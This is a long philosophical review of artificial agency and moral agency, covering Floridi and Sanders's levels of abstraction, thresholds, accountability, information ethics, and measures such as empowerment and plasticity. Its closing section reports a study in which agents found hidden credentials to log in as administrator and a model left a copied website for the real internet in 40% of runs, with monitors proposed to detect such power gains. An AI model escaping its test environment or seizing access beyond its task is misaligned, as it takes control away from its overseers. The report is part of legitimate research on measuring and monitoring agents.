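Floridi replies that people choose levels for a reason, and that the reason needs to be justified. Someone who repairs lifts and someone who rides in them need different observables, and both sets describe real features of the lift. This shows that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but not that the purpose determines whether a system is an agent. A company that wanted its software to take the blame for an accident would also have a reason for choosing a level, and it would probably choose one that leaves out the code.

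Floridi makes a better argument when he warns that, if we stopped counting something as a moral agent once we could trace its behaviour to its designer, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that there are no moral agents, even human ones. Adaptability raises the same problem. Learning in the brain presumably follows rules for how connections between neurons change, so a person described at that level would fail the adaptability condition, just as Menace does when described at the level of its matchboxes. Most people would sooner say that failing at a fine-grained level doesn't count against being an agent, but then it doesn't count against Menace either.

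In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept that agency depends on a choice of description and argue that no theory can avoid this. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to obtain a reward. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. We have to make a decision before we can check each of these conditions, and they call the four decisions together a reference frame.

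The most familiar problem is where to draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The source of an action can be unclear too. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats in a way that a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But a formal method for finding agents in a causal diagram can give different answers depending on which variables researchers include. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count, since a program that always gives the same output for the same input acts differently in different situations without ever changing its policy.

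Goals are the hardest part to identify. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes try to infer a system's goal by asking which rewards its behaviour would maximise. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because all actions are then equally good and any behaviour is optimal. To exclude such answers, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

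Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems stronger than their examples support. They acknowledge that the problem of inferring rewards arises when we observe behaviour without intervening. If we intervene by turning the dial down to 17°, a working thermostat lets the room cool to 17°, while the broken one still heats it to 20°. The goal "keep the room at the temperature on the dial" fits the working thermostat and not the broken one, and no choice of frame will change this. Abel and colleagues present their case as a philosophical argument, and leave the formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

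A fact can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train's speed is different when measured from the platform and from another train, but once we choose a frame, the speed is fixed, and physics gives exact rules for converting one speed into the other. The rules that connect levels in a gradient of abstraction are only partly comparable. They require descriptions at different levels to be consistent about what the system does, but they provide no way to convert a judgment about agency at one level into a judgment at another.

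Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, complain that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They look for a condition in the mechanism instead. An agent's way of transforming its inputs must itself change as a result of the agent's own activity, which they write as:

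T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

T is the current rule for transforming inputs, R is the system's latest output, and G updates the rule. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because it applies the same rule to every temperature reading.

Looking at the mechanism still leaves the observer some choice. G stays fixed, so an observer who counts T as part of the system's state will see a fixed rule, as will an observer of Menace who can see the beads. Thermostats raise a similar difficulty. Kagan and colleagues list classic on/off thermostats among systems without memory and "bang-bang" thermostats among systems with memory, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches fully on or fully off. Kagan and colleagues may mean thermostats that switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between those temperatures, what such a thermostat does depends on what it did last.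 This is an objective fact about the device, but a model that leaves out the gap between the two temperatures won't capture it.

List is a realist who treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of a real capacity. He can accept that we need to choose a level before we can see agency, while denying that our choice creates it. We may not find agency by inspecting the system's smallest parts, just as we wouldn't find a traffic jam by inspecting one car's engine. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, because it explains why the level matters without letting us make something an agent by hiding its code.

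The thermostat hardly passes List's test, since attributing beliefs to it adds almost nothing to a description of its switch. Abel and colleagues might reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, because they suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, an idea they draw from Dennett. Kagan and colleagues exclude the thermostat because of its mechanism. For Floridi, whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, though he says that an autonomous futuristic thermostat, able to regulate its own criteria for operation, would be an agent at a level where an ordinary hospital thermostat is not.

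The difference between a useful description and a real capacity matters more for language models. A user might predict a model's replies well by ascribing wishes to it, while an engineer who can see its internal states might explain the replies better without mentioning wishes. If agency depends on which description is useful, the model may be an agent for the user but not for the engineer. A realist about agency would have to say that the engineer's explanation weakens the user's evidence that the model is an agent.

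Another objection is that something may meet the three conditions and still be only part of an agent. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca applies them to the tentacles of an octopus, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When an octopus fetches an object, nerves in the tentacle, not the brain, determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but isn't an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. Similarly, we should understand what an AI system does in relation to its users, or to the wider system of people and machines in which it operates.

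Figà-Talamanca reads the three conditions as internal properties of a system, but Floridi and Sanders apply them only at a stated level. They could reply that a tentacle is an agent at one level and part of an agent at another. This makes their position consistent but doesn't settle which level to use. Figà-Talamanca at least offers a reason for preferring the larger system, since a tentacle that brings food to the mouth isn't feeding itself. Similarly, an AI system that books a flight does so for someone else's trip, but that alone doesn't rule out its being an agent, because a human travel agent does the same.

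### Agency without intelligence

In the 2013 book, Floridi described artificial agents as neither cognitively intelligent nor morally responsible. A decade later, he applied this idea to language models. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* quotes Floridi's claim that in creating them we have "liberated agency from intelligence". On this view, ChatGPT can act successfully without understanding anything. Menace shows that this is possible, since nobody thinks its matchboxes understand noughts and crosses. Floridi continues the theme in his 2025 work, which Kagan and colleagues cite as an example of an account on which a sufficiently complex thermostat would be an agent.

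People also make it easier for machines to succeed without understanding. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's book on the ethics of AI, describes how we collectively create environments that help AI, "or better, AA" (artificial agency), to succeed. A parcel-sorting machine, for example, needs very little information about parcels because people have put barcodes on them.

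Van Lier objects that language models don't produce meaningful texts by themselves. A user has to choose a suitable prompt, check the result and correct it, all of which requires understanding. The agent is therefore the user and the model together, and that agent has intelligence. Van Lier also argues that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to explain much. Floridi and Sanders begin with a definition that covers anything that affects its surroundings, and they concede that it doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier would call something an agent only if some things are "up to" it. That leaves open whether a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out, is an agent or just high-level automation.

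The earthquake example is unfair to Floridi, who says in *The Ethics of Information* that earthquakes can hardly count as agents and that the opening definition is therefore too abstract. He tries to fix this with the three conditions. But if a whistling pendulum meets them, they are still too broad, and van Lier's worry remains.

Floridi could also reply to the criticism about collaboration. Van Lier grants that the model can generate texts without understanding, so they disagree partly about whether to draw the boundary around the model or around the model and its user. The criticism fits a conversation better than a tool-using loop, which may work through a long task after a single request, with nobody checking each step. The user still chose the task, but employers choose tasks for their employees too, and we usually still consider the employees agents.

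A more serious problem for Floridi is that Menace shows that a system can succeed without understanding, but not that language models do. Describing them at a level with no observables for understanding doesn't show this either, because a description can leave out something that is there. Menace's boxes contain only beads, but a language model may contain representations of the kind that Yetman describes, and researchers disagree about whether those could amount to understanding.

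## Moral agents and moral patients without minds

If a system can be an agent without understanding anything, perhaps it can also do good or evil without understanding anything. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". Their argument in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* has five steps:

1. An action counts morally if it can cause moral good or evil.
2. An agent capable of such actions is a moral agent.
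3. Some artificial systems are interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which makes them agents, and some of their actions can cause good or evil.
4. We can judge an agent by setting a threshold on its observables. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if some action violates it.
5. Nothing in the first four steps mentions free will or mental states, so an artificial system can be a moral agent, and a good or evil one, without having either.

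To make this persuasive, Floridi and Sanders imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both monitor a patient, change their decisions as new information arrives, and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, and if we can't tell which is which, Floridi and Sanders think we should accept both as moral agents. But the description leaves out anything that might distinguish them, so our failure to tell them apart doesn't show that both are moral agents.

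Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Anyone who thinks that moral agents need minds will reject it, so the argument mainly shows what follows from a definition. The definition also relies on the conditions for agency to exclude unwanted cases. An earthquake can kill people, but it isn't a moral agent because it isn't an agent. If a whistling pendulum is an agent, however, then it is also a moral agent if it can injure someone.

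Floridi and Sanders give two reasons for leaving out mental states. The first is that we can't reliably observe them, even in other people. This is true, but courts regularly infer an intention to kill from observable evidence, such as a receipt for poison. The second is that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would still count human beings as sources of good and harm even if humans were zombies without feelings or intentions. This is also true, but consequentialists can count an earthquake as a source of harm too.

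### Setting a threshold for a dosing program

A threshold function takes the values of all the observables at a chosen level of abstraction and returns a number. People then agree on a tolerance, the highest number they will accept. If x_t stands for the observables at time t, f for the function and T for the tolerance, an agent is good at that level when

f(x_t) ≤ T at every time t

Suppose a program controls a hospital patient's insulin. The only observable is her blood sugar, which the doctors want to keep at 8 units. The function is the distance from 8, and the tolerance is 3. Her next three readings are 7, 9 and 12, so the function returns 1, 1 and 4. The last value exceeds the tolerance, so the program is evil. If the hospital had set the tolerance at 4, the program would have been good, even though it would have given the same doses.

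Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. People also have to choose the function, which can matter even more. If the program looks after twenty patients, with nineteen at exactly 8 and one at 18, the average distance from 8 is 0.5, well within the tolerance of 3, but the largest distance is 10. Before it can calculate anything, the hospital has to decide whether good care for nineteen people can make up for endangering the twentieth, which is an old question in ethics. It also has to choose the observables, because at a level that includes only the cost of the insulin, the program might count as excellent even if the patients died.

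Under the rule that a single violation makes an agent evil, the dosing program could become evil just by working long enough. If each dose independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaching the tolerance, the program has about a 63% chance of being evil by the time it has given 10,000 doses. Floridi and Sanders ran into this problem with email filters. They first called a filter's action bad if it misfiled any message, but later suggested that a more realistic standard would allow a fixed percentage of mistakes. To apply that standard to the dosing program, someone would have to decide how many dangerous doses are acceptable.

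They also apply thresholds to Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses. They write that software like Menace, used as the opponent in a commercial computer game, would behave unethically if it still lost after a sufficient learning period, because the game would be too easy and might fail in the market. This sounds more like a product specification than a moral standard. Breaching the insulin threshold seems morally serious because patients may suffer or die, and the formula doesn't explain why that matters. A threshold is a good way to check whether a system meets a moral standard, but people have to justify the standard on other grounds.

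### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders hold that an accountable agent is morally responsible only if it has the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable for both acts but not morally responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although for the dog it is a game. Parents correct small children who are too young to deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders conclude that it is a mistake to reduce all moral assessment to praise and blame.

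If the dosing program gives a fatal overdose, it is accountable, but there is no point in scolding it. Floridi and Sanders propose sanctions that roughly correspond to those for people. The hospital could modify the program and monitor it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. Floridi and Sanders say these measures aren't punishment, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river.

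The river is an awkward example for them, because people build higher banks without thinking the river is a moral agent. A hospital would also withdraw a pump with a cracked tube. If the need to prevent harm is enough to justify all three sanctions, it is unclear what calling the program accountable adds. Air accident investigators look for the causes of a crash without assigning blame, which supports separating the two questions, but they don't need to call a broken fuel pipe a moral agent.

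One possible answer is that accountability covers cases that older moral categories miss. Philosophers traditionally divide evils into moral ones, such as torture, for which people are responsible, and natural ones, such as floods. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, add artificial evil, which comes from things people make. In one example, a computer monitoring a patient restarts during surgery because its software isn't fully compatible with another program. They accept that some artificial evil, such as pollution, is moral evil because it depends directly on what people do. They also think that technology turns natural evils into moral ones, so that a future death from smallpox would be a moral evil. But they argue that we can't always trace an autonomous program's behaviour back to its makers in this way. They compare the makers to parents,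 who may deserve some of the blame for what a child does but not normally all of it.

The comparison understates the responsibility of software companies. A company can test its software on ten thousand simulated patients before release and recall it afterwards, but parents can't do either with a child. Floridi and Sanders also say that someone who supplies a coin is hardly responsible for decisions that other people make by tossing it. That seems right, but a hospital that chose insulin doses by tossing a coin would be responsible for the results.

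### Keeping the designers in view

Several critics worry that calling programs moral agents will let people escape responsibility. Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, doubts that software is autonomous, since people program it to act in a certain way. He also suggests that widening the class of moral agents may weaken people's sense of responsibility. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, argue that a level of abstraction can hide the people behind a computer system. They want descriptions of such systems to include their ties to the people who build and use them.

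Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf make a similar case in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They argue that a program controlled by a fixed table isn't a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Their harder case is a program that can rewrite its whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but they conclude that its designer still has strong moral responsibility. This seems right for the dosing program. Someone who chooses to release a program that can rewrite its own dosing rules takes a larger risk than someone who releases a fixed one, and the program's unpredictability is part of that choice.

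Floridi and Sanders can reply that a program's accountability doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. The program can be accountable for the overdose while the designers are responsible for releasing it too early and the hospital for ignoring the alarms. Floridi even describes the creators of artificial agents as "divinely" responsible for the environments they make. This is a good reply, but the critics would have reason to worry if, as Floridi and Sanders had also written, programs were becoming so autonomous that their creators were no longer accountable for their misbehaviour.

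The critics have less to say about cases in which everyone was careful. A large team might build a program from parts that other people supplied, test it properly, and sell it to a hospital that follows the instructions. The program could still kill someone through an interaction that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Floridi and Sanders want us to stop looking for someone to blame in such a case. We can accept that advice and still change the program without regarding it as a moral agent.

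### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Kenneth Himma bases his objection on consciousness. In *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, he says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. A current language model can do something that looks very much like all four, at least in text. But Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that free choice and moral knowledge both presuppose consciousness, as praise and blame do.

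Floridi and Sanders agree that we shouldn't praise or blame a program. The remaining disagreement is about duties, which Himma holds that moral agents have. An engineer may require a bridge to carry forty tonnes, but the bridge has no duty to do so and does nothing wrong if it collapses. A threshold on blood sugar seems to be the same kind of requirement. The hospital can use it to decide what to demand of the program, but this doesn't show that the program owes the patient anything.

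Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are like moral zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. She says a being needs to have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a program might have a list of values with a number beside each, but it would not value anything, and so could not act for moral reasons. But some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could answer that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear. That would make her claim more plausible, but it also suggests that we can understand a harm without having experienced it, which makes it less obvious why we must have experienced any harm at all.

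In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require conscious experience. Semler distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom we can also hold responsible. This resembles Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility, but Semler's requirements are stricter, because even a deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action, which requires mental states. Semler concludes that artificial moral agents are possible in principle but that existing AI systems, including language models, don't qualify, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence.

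Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and language models have become much more capable since then. That alone would probably not impress Semler, who borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison: learning to climb taller trees won't get us to the moon. The comparison works if a system needs something quite different from greater capability to become a moral agent. But greater capability might be relevant if, as some functionalists think, mental states consist in having internal representations that play the right role. Yetman's argument that language models already use representations gives this possibility some support.

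Semler calls Floridi and Sanders's theory "revisionist", because it changes the definition of a moral agent to accommodate machines, and objects that such theories often don't explain why the definition needed changing. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, make a related criticism by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. We explain an action by citing a belief, as when we say that someone drinks a glass of milk because she believes it will quench her thirst. A program that screens job applicants may have serious moral effects, but on their view it only behaves, because it doesn't understand what fairness is. They conclude that a system can play a moral role without being a moral agent.

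Both sides accept that the dosing program can kill, that it doesn't deserve blame, and that somebody should fix it. They disagree about whether to call it a moral agent. This is partly a question of words, but the choice of words could affect whom a grieving family decides to sue. Brey's term "moral factor" describes the same facts and is less likely to mislead the family.

### Moral worth for everything that exists

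Floridi and Sanders point out that environmental ethics has greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, while most philosophers still think that only people, or groups of people, can be moral agents. They want to enlarge the class of agents as well. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi extends the class of patients to every information object by replacing the environmentalist's concern for life with a concern for existence. Every information object then has some minimal worth, and with it some right to persist and flourish. On this view, the dosing program, the pump, the pump's instruction manual and a stone in the hospital car park are all moral patients.

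*Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (Brey, 2008) reconstructs Floridi's argument that being an information object is enough to give a thing some worth. Most people respect human beings who can't reason because of illness or injury. This respect must therefore rest on something other than the ability to reason, perhaps something that humans share with other animals, such as the capacity to suffer. But many people also respect things that can't suffer, such as a great rock in a wilderness or an ancient temple. The property all these things share is that they are information objects.

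Brey accepts that the argument justifies extending moral concern beyond human beings, and thinks it plausible that some inanimate things deserve respect, but rejects the last step. Different things might have worth for different reasons. All the patients in a hospital are made of atoms, but that isn't why they need treatment, and it doesn't follow that everything made of atoms needs treatment. Brey also points out that we can respect a thing for the sake of other people. We take care of a borrowed hammer because its owner needs it, and of a present someone received from a lover because of what it means to the recipient. The temple might deserve respect because it matters to people alive now or in the future.

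The two views differ on whether the last person alive would do wrong by smashing a statue for fun. On Brey's account, it is hard to see what would be wrong with this, since nobody is left for whom the statue has value. Floridi can say that the statue itself had some claim to continue existing. Readers who feel that the last person does something wrong have some reason to prefer Floridi's view, though they might instead be objecting to the character of someone who enjoys smashing things.

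### Two meanings of entropy

Floridi calls the destruction or corruption of information objects "entropy", and regards any increase in it across the whole environment of information as evil. An object is destroyed if it ceases to exist, and corrupted if it loses some of its properties and so becomes a different, poorer object. Floridi says this is "most emphatically not" the entropy of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Floridi's "information" isn't Shannon's either, and contrasts his theory with that of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who used the physical notions of both information and entropy.

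Shannon's entropy and Floridi's can diverge even in simple cases. Suppose a hospital file records whether each of 1,000 patients is allergic to penicillin, and each patient has a one-in-ten chance of being allergic, independently of the others. Someone who hasn't read the file is uncertain by 0.469 bits about each entry, so the file has 469 bits of Shannon entropy. To encrypt it, a clerk tosses a fair coin for each patient, reverses the entry if the coin lands heads, and keeps the list of tosses as a key. "Yes" and "no" are now equally likely in every entry, so the Shannon entropy rises to 1,000 bits, but nothing has been lost, because anyone with the key can recover the original. If the clerk instead replaces every entry with "no", and the reader knows this, the reader has no uncertainty about the file's contents and its Shannon entropy falls to 0. But the record is gone, and doctors may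 give penicillin to about a hundred people who are allergic to it.

| What the clerk does | Shannon entropy of the file | Entropy in Floridi's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file alone | 469 bits | No increase |
| Encrypts it and keeps the key | 1,000 bits | Little or no increase |
| Encrypts it and burns the only key | 1,000 bits | Increase: the record is lost |
| Replaces every entry with "no" | 0 bits | Increase: the record is lost |

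The second and third cases have the same Shannon entropy, but only one is a disaster. Shannon's theory can describe the difference in terms of mutual information. With the key, the encrypted file carries all 469 bits about the patients' allergies, and without it the file carries none. But nothing in Shannon's theory implies that losing those bits is bad. If the file had recorded 1,000 coin tosses that nobody cared about, deleting it would have removed more bits and harmed nobody.

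Floridi and Sanders acknowledge this need for judgement when they try to make the notion precise. They define an "entropy structure" as an ordering of a computer system's possible states, including its data and programs, from better to worse. An action is good if it never makes the state worse, and evil if there is some state it can make worse. They note that a program that removes data may be destroying something useful, as a virus might, or clearing out data that no other program can reach. People have to decide which states are worse, and can then work out mathematically which actions lead to them. Read strictly, the definition makes an ordinary delete command evil, because in some state it would remove something valuable.

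### Conflicts between things that all have worth

If everything has worth, almost everything we do destroys something of worth. A surgeon who removes a tumour destroys an information object, as does a nurse who throws away a used bandage. Floridi replies that the worth of an information object may be very small, and that other moral considerations can override it. The surgeon has a duty to the tumour in some minimal sense, but the patient's life easily outweighs that duty.

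Brey objects that information ethics doesn't explain why information objects have moral worth. As information objects, a human being and a vat of toxic waste have the same worth. Floridi can say that the human being has additional worth for some other reason, but then that reason decides the case, and information ethics gives us very little guidance. Siponen reports that Floridi's early work ranked information objects, with responsible agents deserving more respect than the rest. This ranking rightly places the human being above the toxic waste, but it depends on awareness and some freedom in planning one's actions, which are very close to the properties that traditional theories use.

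Small amounts of worth can also add up. Suppose a data centre is on fire, and we can save either a guard or two billion files. If each file has a billionth of the worth of a person, the files are worth twice as much as the guard. We would also need to decide at which level of abstraction to count objects, since one file may contain a thousand records. To avoid concluding that we should save the files, Floridi could say that no number of files outweighs a person. The worth of files would then matter only when nothing more important was at stake, as when someone destroys a thing for no reason.

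Minimal worth of this kind is harmless and perhaps even attractive, but it gives AI systems no special standing. Floridi and Sanders think that an artificial agent can be a victim of evil, for example when a virus corrupts it. A company would therefore need some reason to delete an old language model, but the cost of storing it might be enough, and the company would need the same sort of reason to delete an old spreadsheet. If we owe the model more than we owe the spreadsheet, the model must have something the spreadsheet lacks, such as a capacity to suffer.

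## Measuring control and autonomy

Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model that can use tools can change things around it, and this difference is much easier to measure than a capacity to suffer. Floridi and Sanders's three conditions only sort systems into agents and non-agents at a chosen level of abstraction. Other researchers use information theory to calculate how much a system can change its surroundings, how strongly they influence it, and how far it determines its own next state. They can do this without knowing whether the system understands anything.

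### Empowerment

Empowerment is the channel capacity from a system's actions to what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as something that any animal or robot could usefully increase, whatever its body or habitat. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person, and in each case part of the benefit is having more options. The formula is

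E = max I(A; O), taken over all distributions p(a)

where A is a sequence of one or more actions and O is what the system's sensors register afterwards.

Suppose a robot on a grid can see which square it is on, and can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the robot can end up on only three squares and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A robot with only one available action would have 0 bits, even if that action moved it across the grid. Over two steps there are 25 sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. The robot can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

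Capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on how the robot actually chooses. A robot that always heads for its charger, one that wanders at random and one that never moves all have 2.32 bits in the open, provided they have the same wheels and sensors. Empowerment therefore measures what a system could bring about, regardless of what it wants. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" (their quotation marks) that can perform any sequence of actions. The calculation assumes this freedom, so a high score can't be evidence that the system has it.

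The original definition also counts only the effects that a system can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Suppose our thermostat's heating always warms the room within an hour, and the room always cools without it. The capacity from the thermostat's switching to the later state of the room is 1 bit, but the capacity from its switching to its own next reading is only 0.531 bits, because one reading in ten is wrong. The state of the surroundings seems more morally relevant than the system's perception of it. A factory that poisons a river and never tests the water has no empowerment over the river in the original sense, even though it affects whether the fish die.

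Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to measure agency. Their simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. At the start, going left and going right have the same expected results, so the agent has two distinguishable options, choosing a side or visiting the cue, and 1 bit of empowerment. If it visits the cue, it learns where the cheese is. All three actions then lead to different results, and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. If it goes straight to one side instead, it can't leave, and its empowerment falls to 0. Wilson and colleagues describe these three situations as intermediate, high and zero agency.

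The example shows how knowledge can increase control, but it is a poor reason to equate control with agency, because empowerment depends on a system's situation as well as on the system itself. The agent that walks into the trap has the same preferences and way of choosing as it had before. A prisoner in a locked cell has few options but is still an agent.

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, defined above, from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions that an agent's preferences leave open. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere, but she will shoot. In the maze, an agent that always prefers cheese will always visit the cue and then take the cheese. It reliably gets what it wants, but its actual empowerment is zero, the same as that of an agent that can't do anything.

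### Plasticity

We usually expect an agent to respond to its surroundings as well as affect them. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the most information that can flow from a system's observations to its actions:

P = max I(O → A), taken over a set of environments

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i

We calculate plasticity by working out, at each step, how much the observations so far reveal about the present action beyond what earlier actions reveal, and then adding up the results. A thermostat that switches the heating according to two possible readings has a plasticity of up to 1 bit per reading. A heater on a timer has none, because what it does depends only on the time.

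A system can be plastic without learning anything. A language model with fixed weights is highly plastic, since different prompts produce very different replies. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) therefore suggests reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the system's internal parameters change.

In Abel and colleagues' mathematics, swapping actions and observations turns an agent into an environment. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment over it. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. The two quantities also limit each other. For one agent in one environment, over the same n steps, the information that actually flows each way obeys

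E + P ≤ n × log₂ m

where m is the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. This is because the two flows add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, which has a ceiling. A device with two actions and two readings has at most 1 bit per step to divide between influencing and being influenced.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can respond to the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. The mouse can still have a lot of both responsiveness and control over its lifetime by spending some of its time at each end.

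Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If they mean actual empowerment, a deterministic thermostat isn't an agent, because its switching adds no information beyond its readings. A thermostat whose switch sometimes sticks at random meets the condition, but a fault can hardly turn something into an agent. If they mean potential empowerment, every working thermostat is an agent, because it responds to the room and could affect it. This second reading is consistent, but it adds little to the textbook definition of an agent as something that receives percepts and performs actions.

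### Autonomy and individuality

Neither empowerment nor plasticity measures how far a system determines its own next state. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed two measures of this in *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective* (2008). Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, write them as

A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

where S is the system's present state, S′ is its next state and E is the present state of its environment. A* is the information that the system's present state carries about its next one. A is the information it adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.

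Either A or A* can be the larger. Suppose a weathervane points east or west with equal probability, and the wind never changes. Its present direction predicts its next direction perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the wind can predict the next direction without looking at the weathervane, so A is 0. Now suppose a lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and someone presses the button half the time. The lamp's present state alone doesn't help predict its next state, so A* is 0. But once we know whether someone is pressing the button, the present state determines the next one, so A is 1 bit. A seems closer to what we mean by autonomy, since it doesn't count the steadiness of the wind as autonomy in the weathervane.

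A third quantity, I(S′; E | S), is the information that flows in from the environment. If it is 0, the system is informationally closed, which means that once we know its present state, knowing the environment doesn't help us predict its next one. A clock with twelve equally likely hour positions is closed, and has log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, of autonomy on both measures. A good nurse is far from closed, because what she does next depends on how her patients are. Information-theoretic autonomy is therefore quite different from the autonomy philosophers prize, which is roughly the ability to live by one's own reasons. Those reasons often require us to pay attention to our surroundings.

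In the published version, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer and colleagues use such quantities to find where one individual ends and the next begins. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Under this definition, individuality is a matter of degree, and individuals can contain other individuals, as a colony contains ants. An individual doesn't need a membrane or the ability to reproduce, so visitors to another planet could search for individuals without knowing what life there is made of. They would measure many variables over time, divide them into a system and an environment in different ways, and see which systems' present states best predict their future states. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that this search is large, because n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, which is more than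 a million for twenty variables.

### Estimating the empowerment of language models

We can count the squares on a grid, but an agent browsing the web may meet too many different pages to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called EELMA. It estimates "effective empowerment", which is how many bits of information the model's action gives about a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the model visits. This measure depends on what the model tends to do, so it is closer to actual empowerment than to channel capacity.

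EELMA first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same position get similar lists. It then learns to pick out the true later observation from decoys taken from other runs, once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. The improvement from including the action is the estimate, in bits.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are simple enough that effective empowerment can be calculated directly, and EELMA's estimates ranked the states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model reworded the descriptions, direct counting treated each wording as a new state and was off by about 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13. Removing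 the instruction to reason before acting lowered the models' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

They then studied GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and a Qwen model on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, which is negative because of the approximation. A monitor could use such a jump to detect that an agent has gained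 a new power, even one that nobody had listed in advance.

A model can score high while failing its tasks. In a test on a copy of Reddit, the Qwen model left the site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did very badly, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models made up invalid commands and received a different error message for each, so their actions carried a lot of information about what happened next.

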